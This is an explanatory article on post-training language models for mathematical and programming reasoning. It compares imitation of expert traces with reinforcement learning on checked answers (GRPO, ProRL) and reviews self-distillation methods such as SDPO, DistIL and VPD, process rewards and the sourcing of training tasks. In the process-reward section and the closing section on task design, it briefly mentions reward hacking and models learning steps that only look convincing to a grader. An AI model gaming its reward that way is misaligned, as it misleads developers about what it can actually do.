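In *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested fine-tuning and reinforcement learning separately and together, using demonstrations generated by DeepSeek-R1. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B scored 76.9 points with fine-tuning alone and 78.1 when reinforcement learning followed. They estimate that reinforcement learning alone would level off at 74.3. The gap between the two methods was far larger for Llama3.2-3B, a weaker model that started at 2.1 points. Reinforcement learning alone raised its score only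 to 3.0, while fine-tuning raised it to 67.7 and reinforcement learning then added up to 2.7 more.

So demonstrations followed by reinforcement learning can in principle take a model past its experts, but in these experiments reinforcement learning added only one to three points. Ding and colleagues were comparing training methods and did not set out to test whether the student could overtake DeepSeek-R1.

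### How many demonstrations, how hard, and at what price

In 2025, Ye and colleagues argued in *LIMO* ("Less Is More for Reasoning") that a few hundred carefully chosen solutions are enough to bring out reasoning in a model that already has the necessary knowledge. Ding and colleagues tested this idea with sets of about 1,000, 102,000 and 889,000 reasoning traces.

The smallest set brought Qwen2.5-7B to 74.1 points with 2.3 exaFLOPs of training compute (an exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations), while the largest set needed 174.6 exaFLOPs to reach the same score. But the smallest set could improve the score little further, and the largest eventually brought the model to 77.3.

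The largest set also left the most room for improvement through reinforcement learning, an estimated 7.3 points on average. The smallest left 4.9 and the middle set only 3.6, so the room for improvement didn't rise steadily with the size of the set.

Llama3.2-3B shows the effect of quantity much more clearly. After both stages of training, its best scores were:

| Demonstrations | Score |
|---|---|
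| 1,000 | 25.0 |
| 102,000 easy | 53.9 |
| 102,000 hard | 56.4 |
| 889,000 | 70.4 |

Ding and colleagues conclude that the amount of data sets a model's potential and that difficulty acts as a multiplier. The first claim is well supported. "Multiplier" is a strong word for the effect of difficulty, because replacing easy traces with hard ones added 2.5 points here, while increasing the number of traces from 1,000 to 889,000 added 45.

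The results also suggest why *LIMO*'s claim seemed convincing. A thousand examples took Qwen2.5 most of the way to its best fine-tuned score but helped Llama far less, presumably because Qwen2.5 had already learned a lot of mathematics. The number of demonstrations a model needs therefore depends on what it already knows.

The timing of the switch to reinforcement learning also matters. Ding and colleagues got the best results by fine-tuning until the loss on held-out traces stopped falling before starting reinforcement learning. With the largest set, this gave Qwen2.5 an estimated asymptote of 84.0 points, compared with 80.7 when they switched early. Fine-tuning for much too long reduced what reinforcement learning could add.

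Nobody could afford to buy demonstrations on this scale from people. Mendes and colleagues say that an expert solution to a very hard problem could cost more than $1,000, citing a 2025 *Scientific American* article about mathematicians trying to outsmart an AI. The figure is rough and second-hand, and they avoided the expense by using solutions that were already online. At $1,000 each, the 669 olympiad proofs would cost about $670,000, which a large developer could easily afford, but 889,000 solutions would cost almost $900 million. The computing cost of DAIL is tiny by comparison. Once the rewritten solutions exist, each pass through the data takes about six minutes on one H100, a chip widely used for AI training.

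It therefore makes sense to pay people for solutions to problems that no model can solve, and to use methods like DAIL to get as much as possible out of each solution. When developers need hundreds of thousands of demonstrations, they have to get them from AI models, so the expert that the student has to surpass is another model.

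## Learning from checked answers, and whether it adds new abilities

Developers who have no stronger model to copy can still train a model by checking its answers and rewarding the correct ones. The reward doesn't depend on what an expert could do, so it sets no built-in limit at human level. But the model has to find correct answers by itself before training can make them more likely, and researchers disagree about how far this can extend the model's original abilities.

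### One training update

Much of this work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. One update has four steps:

1. The model makes a group of $G$ attempts at the same problem.
2. A grader gives each attempt a reward $r_i$, for example 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The training program computes each attempt's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of the group.
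4. The program adjusts the model's weights so that the tokens of attempts with a positive advantage become more probable and those of attempts with a negative advantage become less probable.

The advantage of attempt $i$ is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)} .$$

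Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at the earlier counting problem and four of them reach the correct answer, 46. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one attempt were correct, it would get +3.87 and the others would get −0.26 each. A rare success therefore has a larger effect on the model than a common one. On an easy problem with 15 correct attempts, each success gets only +0.26 and the single failure gets −3.87.

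An older method, proximal policy optimization, makes a similar comparison by training a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's mean instead, which saves a lot of memory and computation. GRPO also limits how far one update can push each token's probability, and it can include a penalty for diverging from an earlier version of the model.

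Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If a model writes faulty code, notices the mistake and fixes it, GRPO reinforces the faulty code along with the fix, as *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) points out. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the usual name for training on checked answers.)

### When every attempt fails

If all 16 attempts fail or all succeed, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so the formula divides zero by zero. Standard implementations then set every advantage to zero, according to *SCOPE-RL* (2026). *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward then has no effect on the weights, leaving only the penalty for drifting, if there is one.

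The pass@k formula, with $G$ in place of $k$, gives the chance that a group contains at least one success:

| Pass rate | Chance of a success in 16 attempts | In 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 28% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 12% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 1.3% |

If a model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts, making more attempts will produce a correct answer. At a pass rate of 0.01%, it would need about 6,900 attempts for an even chance of at least one success, and the developer pays for all the failures. Developers therefore choose problems that the model can already solve some of the time. What the model learns from easier problems may also raise its pass rate on a harder one.

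### AlphaGo Zero and what language tasks lack

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built to play the board game Go, is the best-known case of a machine surpassing all human players by learning from a reward. It started with only the rules, whereas an earlier program, AlphaGo, learned from human games before it played against itself. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in 2016.

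*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes how AlphaGo Zero learned. The program started with random moves. Before each move, it used a neural network to explore 1,600 simulated continuations, and this search usually found a better move than the network's own first choice. Training then adjusted the network to match the search's choices more closely and to predict the winner more accurately. The improved network made the next search stronger, and the cycle repeated.

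After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. That network predicted human moves better than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within its first 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero also came to prefer corner sequences that human players had not known. In DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote that the method was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

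Go suits this kind of training unusually well because the rules determine the winner of every finished game, so the grading is always correct. Answer keys in mathematics are almost as reliable, but no rule determines whether a legal argument is persuasive.

Self-play also provides unlimited practice at the right level, because the opponent improves along with the player. Even when both sides move at random, one of them wins, so there is something to learn from every game. But a language model that faces a problem far beyond its ability scores zero on every attempt, and someone has to find it an easier one.

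Search also made AlphaGo Zero much stronger. The final version had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, which is slightly below the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015. GRPO samples the model's own attempts and changes how likely they are, so it has no comparable way to find better answers than the model would normally give.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point to another difference, which is that there are vastly more possible texts than possible moves in Go. A model that wrote random tokens would practically never earn a reward, so training has to start from a base model that already writes sensible solutions. This lets the model earn rewards, but it may also restrict it to the kinds of solution the base model tends to write, since anything very different is likely to be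 nonsense and earn no reward.

### The evidence that training only makes models more reliable

Yue and colleagues tested whether training adds new abilities by giving base models and their trained versions the same number of attempts at each problem, up to 1,024. They compared coverage, the share of problems a model solves at least once. If training adds abilities, the trained model should solve some problems that the base model never solves, however many attempts it gets.

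The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems. On problems held back for testing, the share solved in one attempt rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, but the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. On AIME 2024, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, including all 19 that a trained version solved.

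A model that makes a thousand attempts can reach a correct number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on the hardest problems the models had solved. On a set of school-level word problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The programming results also suggest that luck isn't the explanation, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

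They go further and argue that the trained model's reasoning was already present in the base model, since the base model assigns the trained model's solutions about the same probability as its own most typical ones. This part of the argument is weaker because the test covered only two AIME problems.

By contrast, a model trained on demonstrations, in this case DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces, had higher coverage than its base model at every number of attempts. This means it had learned reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 that the base model rarely or never produced.

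Later work has found similar patterns. In a test reported by *What Broke & Why*, the base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts, and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. The developers cancelled a longer training run because of this result. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined models' internal representations and concluded that training improves arithmetic by changing which answers the model gives, not how it represents reasoning errors.

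### ProRL and the case for new abilities

NVIDIA researchers reached a more optimistic conclusion in 2025 with ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), which trains for more steps on a wider variety of tasks. It also periodically updates the earlier version of the model from which the penalty measures drift, so the model can move further from its starting point. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), ProRL produced sustained gains in coverage on some difficult programming tasks and on tasks unlike those in training, but levelled off on others. Its developers argued that coverage falls only in specialised areas where the base model is already well trained.

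A later paper, *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), shares four authors with ProRL and reports a more demanding test. It compared two versions of the ProRL model with their starting model on about 3,400 questions, allowing up to 16,384 attempts on some of them. The first version solved 36 questions that the starting model had failed, but failed 163 that the starting model had solved. For the second version, the figures were 48 and 175.

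ProRL mostly made the model more reliable. On a hard graph-colouring task, it raised the share of questions answered correctly in one attempt from 12% to 96%, but both the original and the trained model solved every question within 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, the trained model did better than the original with one attempt (28% against 4%) but worse with 1,024 (30% against 40%).

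The results still partly support ProRL's developers. Of the 48 questions that the second version gained, 39 were outside mathematics. On three puzzle tasks, the first version stayed ahead of the starting model up to the largest number of attempts tested. So prolonged training did extend what the model could do in some areas, but the model lost more coverage elsewhere than it gained.

*MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark to test whether training adds new abilities. It has 181 competition-style problems and lists which ones each of a range of small open models failed in all 1,024 attempts. If a model solves one of its failed problems after further training, that counts as a gain. Models trained with reinforcement learning, including ProRL's, solved few of these problems. The problems were solvable, since at least one of two stronger OpenAI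 models had solved each of them in two attempts.

### Why coverage can fall while a model learns

A model may have learned something new even if its coverage falls, because losses on some problems can hide gains on others. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that standard training produces such losses almost automatically. If a problem has a pass rate of one in eight, pass@256 is already practically 100%, so further training on it can't raise coverage. But that training still shifts probability toward the solutions the model already prefers, which can leave too little for the unusual approaches that other problems need.

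In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B went through its training problems 20 times. Between the fifth and the last round, average pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Early in training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed in 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

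Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems for which none of the model's eight attempts had succeeded. This raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks. The model learns nothing from such groups under GRPO, but this setup gave each failed attempt a reward of −1 without comparing it with the group. Training could therefore make the failed answers less likely, leaving more probability for everything else. The result is fairly strong evidence that the fall in coverage is partly a side effect of how developers train, and that they can avoid some of it.

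*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) predicts losses on problems the base model solves only rarely, because training may settle on a wrong approach before the model has sampled the right one. Easy problems are not at risk, and problems the base model never solves have no coverage to lose.

### Fewer routes, and some unfamiliar ones

The most detailed comparison comes from October 2026. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems, using GRPO with 16 attempts per problem. They then gave the base model and the trained model 1,024 attempts at each test problem. The scores are percentages:

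| Test | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@1024 before | pass@1024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoxNet (planning puzzles) | 3.8 | 9.9 | 34.0 | 51.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 | 24.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7 | 25.8 | 63.1 | 63.7 |
| MATH500 | 73.0 | 87.1 | 97.8 | 96.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 36.7 | 46.0 | 100.0 | 97.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 | 33.5 | 90.0 | 83.3 |

Pass@1 rose on every test, but coverage rose on some and fell on others. The largest gain was on BoxNet, where the model has to plan how to move coloured boxes to their targets. The base model rarely solved these puzzles, which fits ProRL's argument that training can add more where the base model is weak.

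The two AIME differences mean little because another set of attempts could easily change either one. The fall on AIME 2024 comes from two problems, one of which the base model solved three times in 1,024 attempts and the other only once. The rise on AIME 2025 also comes from two problems, one of which the trained model solved only once. The gain on BoxNet is more convincing because it amounts to 17 more puzzles out of 100.

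Training sometimes greatly changed a model's success rate on individual problems. Cheng and colleagues also trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model, on the same mathematics problems, and its successes on one BoxNet puzzle rose from 0 to 749 in 1,024 attempts. Success rates also fell sharply on some problems. After training that included programming problems, Qwen3 never solved a programming task that the base model had solved 375 times in 1,024 attempts, because all of its programs were too slow.

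Cheng and colleagues compared the overall strategies that Qwen3 used before and after mathematics training. They took 16 responses per model to each of 240 questions. One language model described the strategy in each response and grouped similar ones, and another checked the work. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. But 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 responses to the same question.

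These absent routes are weak evidence of new abilities. If the base model uses a route 2% of the time, there is a 72% chance that none of 16 responses will use it. A second set of 16 responses from the base model would contain some routes that the first set lacked, so part of the 12.7% would have appeared without training.

One of the paper's examples suggests a more modest explanation. On a question about finding patterns in text, all 16 of the base model's responses compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's responses used binary search, a much faster method. Yet the base model had used binary search in half of its responses to another question. It could already use the method, and training seems to have made it do so more widely.

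Cheng and colleagues explain their results with a mathematical model in which a language model picks a strategy from a fixed library and then carries it out. Training favours the strategies that worked on the training problems. They prove that this alone can raise or lower coverage, depending on whether the test problems need the same strategies. Gains like the one on BoxNet can therefore be explained without new strategies, but the proof can't rule out that new ones emerged, because it assumes a fixed library.

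### What counts as a new ability

Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so in the strictest sense training never makes a new answer possible. Wu and colleagues therefore ask whether a model can find an answer within a realistic number of attempts. By that standard, Gemma gained an ability on the puzzle that it never solved in 1,024 attempts before training and solved 749 times in 1,024 afterwards. Its earlier pass rate was probably below 0.3%, and few users would have made enough attempts to find a solution. Gemma could still have improved by favouring strategies it already had.

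Greater reliability may often be enough for a model to pass human experts. If training takes a model from one correct answer in a hundred attempts to 95, it could outperform a typical professional without acquiring any new knowledge. The base model's coverage also isn't capped at the level of a human expert, since imitation alone can take a model past individual experts.

The dispute matters more for results that no human has achieved. If training can only amplify what a base model already does occasionally, the model must make a discovery by chance at least once before it can learn from it. This is less restrictive in fields such as formal mathematics, where a proof checker can test millions of attempts to find a single success. The experiments here are weak evidence of where the limit lies for the most capable systems, because the models had at most 32 billion parameters and most training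 runs were short. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training could eventually take a model beyond what its base model can do.

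## Learning from feedback that says what went wrong

An outcome reward shows that an attempt failed but not why. Compilers, tests and critics can often supply the reason, and since early 2026 many researchers have tried to train models on this feedback. They hope models will learn more from each attempt, and learn something even from problems where every attempt fails. So far the method has worked well in some settings and badly in others.

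### One score for thousands of tokens

After a failed attempt, a training program has to determine which of the model's choices to discourage. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Hübotter and colleagues show a 5,549-token answer to a chemistry question from a model trained with GRPO. The final answer is wrong, so GRPO would give every token the same negative advantage.

Information theory puts a limit on what a right-or-wrong score can convey. If the model's pass rate is $p$, the score carries on average

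$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. The maximum is 1 bit, at a pass rate of 50%. At 2% it is about 0.14 bits, because almost every attempt fails and one more failure tells the developer very little. At 0.1% it is about 0.01 bits. By comparison, an error message that picks out one line of a 100-line program can carry up to 6.6 bits about the location alone.

Low pass rates also make training noisy. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified version of reinforcement learning in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*. They find that, at a pass rate of $p$, reliably estimating even one part of the weight update takes on the order of $1/p$ attempts, or about 50 when the pass rate is 2%.

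### How SDPO uses an error message

Hübotter and colleagues introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) in January 2026. In SDPO, the same model acts as both student and teacher. The student sees only the problem, while the teacher also sees the feedback.

1. The student makes several attempts at a problem.
2. A grader checks each attempt and returns feedback, such as an error message. If another attempt at the same problem succeeded, the teacher sees that solution too.
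3. The teacher goes through the student's original attempt and computes, at each position, how probable it now finds each possible next token. It doesn't write a new solution.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

In symbols, training minimises

$$\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\big),$$

where $x$ is the problem, $f$ the feedback, $y_{<t}$ the attempt up to token $t$, and $\pi_\theta$ the model's next-token probabilities. The training program holds the teacher's side fixed during each update. Otherwise the teacher could close the gap by learning to ignore the feedback.

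Each token now gets its own advantage, which is positive if the feedback makes the token more probable and negative if less. In one example, Qwen3-8B had to write a function that returns all numbers from 1 to $n$, and the feedback on its program was "Don't include n." The teacher's probabilities differed from the student's mainly in the part that sets the end of the range, so training would change that part and leave most of the program alone. This takes little extra computation, because a model can score existing text much faster than it can write new text.

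### Strong results, and a retest on new problems

Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming contest problems. Qwen3-8B rose from 27.9% to 48.8% with SDPO and to 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. On science questions and tool use, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. The grader for those tasks returned only right or wrong, so SDPO used one of the model's own successful attempts as feedback.

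On the programming problems, after 60 training steps, the model reached 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with its own successful solutions alone, and 48.3% with both. So the messages helped, but they were most useful alongside a working solution.

A later study casts doubt on what the model had learned. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, point out that the LiveCodeBench experiment used the same problems for training and evaluation, holding back only some of the tests for each problem. They repeated it with half of the problems kept out of training. After 200 steps, scores on the new problems had changed by these numbers of percentage points:

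| Model | SDPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | −9.9 | +2.6 |

SDPO raised scores on the training problems by 17 to 18 points, even when the programs were run on tests the model hadn't seen. The programs were therefore mostly correct, but the model had learned to solve those particular problems rather than to program better in general. Such a small training set makes memorising likely, yet models trained with GRPO on the same set improved on new problems. On the Qwen3 models, GRPO also overtook SDPO on the training problems after about 160 steps, but the original comparison stopped at 80.

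SDPO's gains in science were limited to the subject the model trained on. Averaged over four sciences and tool use, Qwen3-8B's accuracy in the area it trained on rose from 49.6% to about the same level with both methods, 66.1% with SDPO and 67.0% with GRPO. But training on one science with SDPO lowered average accuracy in the other areas by 7 to 17 points, while GRPO raised it slightly.

The retest doesn't undermine another experiment by Hübotter and colleagues, in which the only aim was to solve one particular problem. They took nine programming problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solved in 64 attempts and trained the model on one problem at a time, using the error messages from its failures. Within 2,750 attempts, the model found a solution in 53.2% of cases, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling without training and 35.6% for a long conversation that kept the earlier feedback in context.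 Training with an outcome reward would have had no effect until the model first solved the problem.

Nine problems is a small sample, and Hübotter and colleagues included only those that at least one method could solve. Still, this experiment is the most relevant to surpassing humanity's best results, because researchers facing an open problem need only one solution and don't mind if the model learns nothing else.

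### When a better teacher gives bad directions

SDPO assumes that a student improves as it moves towards a better-informed teacher. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, prove that this can fail even if the teacher really is better. Their counterexample has three possible answers, which the following numbers illustrate:

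| Answer | Reward | Student's probability | Teacher's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 50% | 1% |
| Bad | 0 | 40% | 49% |

The student's average reward is 0.35 and the teacher's is 0.505. SDPO responds to the ratio between the student's and teacher's probabilities for each answer. This ratio is by far the largest for the mediocre answer, which the student gives 50 times as often as the teacher does. An idealised small update therefore makes the mediocre answer less likely. But about 70% of the probability it loses goes to the bad answer, which the student already favours over the excellent one, and the average reward falls.

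The proof concerns single updates. If the teacher in this example never changed and training continued long enough, the student would match it and score 0.505. In practice the teacher changes along with the student, and developers stop training early, so a run might never make up the loss.

A second problem arises when an early decision causes trouble much later. Suppose a program's first line commits it to an unsuitable data structure, which causes an error 200 lines later. The teacher may still assign the first line a high probability and assign a low probability only to the later code. SDPO then corrects the later code but not the first line. Agrawal and colleagues construct a two-step task in which this kind of training gets stuck at an average reward of 1/3, while training that takes later consequences into account reaches 2/5.

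Their alternative, DistIL, changes both parts of the method. It trains the student on the teacher's probabilities directly, with the penalty

$$-\sum_v \pi_T(v)\log \pi_\theta(v)$$

at each position, where $v$ runs over the possible next tokens and $\pi_T$ is the teacher. In the three-answer example, this sends more than 80% of the probability taken from the mediocre answer to the excellent one. DistIL also holds each token responsible for the disagreement that follows it, so early choices that lead to trouble become less likely. Agrawal and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, small updates then improve the student whenever the teacher is better on average.

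Qwen3-8B averaged 76.1% across four sciences when trained with DistIL, 73.0% with SDPO and 71.1% with the better of two versions of GRPO. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the scores were 48.2%, 46.7% and 40.5% in the same order. The programming test followed SDPO's design, so Adhinarta and colleagues' objection probably applies to it too.

Another experiment with DistIL trained models on 738 mathematics problems chosen to be so hard that GRPO had no successes to learn from. GRPO left the models' scores unchanged. With correct solutions as feedback, DistIL raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 50.3% to 55.3% on AIME 2025, and Qwen3-8B from 66.9% to 71.1%. The AIME problems were not in the training set, so what the models learned had transferred to new problems.

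It is less clear that the models learned this from the solutions. Adhinarta and colleagues examined a related method, On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD), in which the teacher sees a worked solution. They ran the teacher in Qwen3's "thinking" mode, which produces long reasoning traces, and tested the student with that mode off. The student's average on three mathematics contests rose from 19.3% to 33.1% when the teacher saw the right solution, to 33.2% when it saw the solution to a different problem, and to 44.6% when it saw no solution. The student had mostly learned to reason at length, as the teacher did.

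### Base models and hard mathematics

SDPO never trains its teacher to use feedback. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (Li, Nijkamp and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method, VPD, that adds this training. Given the feedback on each attempt, the teacher learns to make successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. The student then learns from the improved teacher, which is updated once for every five student updates.

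With Qwen3-8B, VPD scored 49.6% on LiveCodeBench and 77.2% on science questions, both two to three points above SDPO. When the model wrote its own critiques of its failed attempts, without seeing a correct one, VPD reached 78.1% on the science questions. But the programming test again used SDPO's design.

Li and colleagues also found two settings where the approach breaks down. When they started from a base model, SDPO's accuracy soon collapsed to almost zero. VPD delayed the collapse but still did worse than GRPO. The researchers suspect that a base model can't interpret the feedback because it hasn't been trained to follow instructions. This would explain why SDPO also does little for small models, and does worse than GRPO on one with 1.5 billion parameters.

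In the other setting, hard mathematics, SDPO collapsed again, VPD delayed the decline, and GRPO performed best. Li and colleagues suggest that because one flawed step can ruin a derivation, imprecise guidance at every token does more harm than scoring only the result.

*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation. A teacher that has seen the answer expresses little doubt, so the student learns to stop expressing doubt too. This speeds up learning on familiar problems, but on new ones the student needs to notice when an approach isn't working. The paper reports performance drops of up to 40%.

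Hübotter and colleagues had presented shorter reasoning as an advantage. The SDPO model used 764 tokens to correctly answer the chemistry question that took the GRPO model 5,549. The two findings are compatible, since much of the GRPO model's hesitation was repetition of the same calculation, but it is difficult to remove only the useless doubt.

In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, Robert and Qader (2026) report that more than 200 papers on self-distillation with extra information had appeared by August 2026. They identify the field's main problem as collapse, a progressive narrowing of the ways a model can reason.

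### Learning from a critic's comments

Song and colleagues use written criticism differently. Their model makes an attempt, receives a comment and writes a second attempt, and a grader scores both. Their first method makes the model more likely to give the second attempt in immediate response to the problem if that attempt scored above the average first attempt, and less likely if it scored below. The comment changes which answers the model tries, but the grader's scores determine which ones training reinforces. The second method also trains the model to predict the critic's comments.

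The learner was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, wrote the comments. The scores below are for first attempts without any comment, in percent except for story writing, which another language model marked out of 10:

| Task | Before | GRPO | Learning from second attempts | Predicting comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
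| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500, after training on DeepMath | 37.6 | 55.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| LitBench (story writing) | 4.2 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

The gains are very large on puzzles but more modest in mathematics, perhaps because the mathematics test problems differed more from the training problems. Showing the model comments during ordinary reinforcement learning improved its second attempts on Knights and Knaves but left its first attempts at 35.2%.

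Song and colleagues tested whether the content of the comments mattered by replacing each one with a statement of whether the answer was correct. The first method then did clearly worse. This is good evidence that the explanations helped, but the critic had about 30 times as many parameters as the learner. Some of the improvement may have come from the critic's greater knowledge, which a developer training the world's best model could not draw on.

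### Scoring each step

Process rewards are an older way to locate mistakes. They mark each step of a solution as right or wrong, so a 20-step solution can receive up to 20 bits of feedback. The marks show where the reasoning failed, but not how to fix it.

The best-known early experiment is *Let's Verify Step by Step*, by Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI (2023). According to *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), people judged individual steps of mathematical solutions, and the researchers used these judgments to train a model that classifies steps as valid or invalid. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits the experiment with showing that step-level supervision can be highly effective in mathematics.

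Human judgments are expensive, so researchers looked for substitutes. Math-Shepherd, a method from 2024, has a model continue a solution several times from a given step and checks how many continuations reach the right answer. If six of eight succeed from step 4 but only one of eight from step 5, step 5 is probably a mistake. This takes a lot of computing. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) also notes that the estimate can be wrong about whether a step is correct. A model may recover from a bad step or go wrong after a good one.

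Fan and colleagues train a grader without step labels. The grader writes out its reasoning, marks each step and then predicts whether the final answer is right. Training rewards only that last prediction, on the theory that checking steps carefully leads to better predictions. They trained a 4-billion-parameter grader on only 3,200 solutions, and it performed strongly on a test of finding errors.

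A grader trained on examples can make systematic errors, and a model trained against it may learn to write steps that only look convincing. *VeriGate* (2026) therefore warns against naively using step scores as the main reward. Other methods give step scores a supporting role. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes a programming method that rewards good reasoning only if the finished program is correct. *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (2026) uses step scores to choose which partial attempts get more computing, but the reward still depends only on the outcome.

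### What each source can correct

How far a model can improve from feedback depends on where the feedback comes from. A program that divides by zero crashes whether a beginner or the world's best programmer wrote it. Compilers, tests and experiments can therefore reveal mistakes in any expert's work. But tests cover only what someone thought to check, and an error message usually describes a symptom, so the model has to find the cause.

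Human critics can correct only the mistakes they notice. If they object to a correct but unfamiliar step, training may push the model away from a discovery. But finding a mistake is often easier than solving the problem, and a mathematician may spot a gap in a proof they could not have written. Comments can therefore take a model past the critic's ability to solve problems, though probably not far past the critic's ability to judge solutions. Song and colleagues' experiments don't show where that limit lies for human critics, because their critic was a language model.

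A model that acts as its own teacher must already be able to understand the feedback. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) found that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 64% of a set of very hard problems when it could see the worked solutions, and 1% when it could not. But when they showed Qwen3 models of three sizes partial solutions containing an error, the models flagged only 13% to 26% of them, even with the correct solution in view. The models could use a solution to reach the answer without recognising where another attempt had gone wrong. An error message points to the fault more directly, so it may be easier to learn from than a worked solution.

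This limit can rise during training, because the teacher also gains what the student learns. In Hübotter and colleagues' programming experiment, the student ended up more accurate than the teacher had been at the start. The teacher also doesn't need to be able to solve the problem. In their experiment on single hard problems, the initial teacher, given one round of feedback, produced no correct solutions for 78% of the problems, but repeated small corrections eventually led the model to solve many of them.

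## The supply of problems worth training on

Rich feedback lets a model learn more from each attempt, but the model still needs problems to attempt. A developer could easily generate a billion primary-school sums, but a leading model would learn nothing from them. Problems it can still learn from are much scarcer, and become scarcer as it improves.

### What makes a problem useful

A problem is useful for training if a grader can check the answer, the model solves it on only some attempts, and it differs enough from the other problems. Barber and Denain's interviews, published in early 2026, show how people who build and buy training tasks apply these conditions.

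The interviewees cared most about preventing reward hacking, so that a model earns a high reward only by doing the task. Several also wanted tasks easy enough for the model to pass at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. These standards are similar, since a model with a 2% pass rate will usually succeed at least once in 64 attempts. If the model never succeeds, the task may be impossible. To rule this out, a second person can try to solve it without seeing the answer.

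One interviewee suggested dropping a task when its pass rate reaches about 70%. The model could still learn from it, but would learn more from the same number of attempts at a harder task. The interviewee also recommended mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because training on the easier ones can help the model start to solve the hardest.

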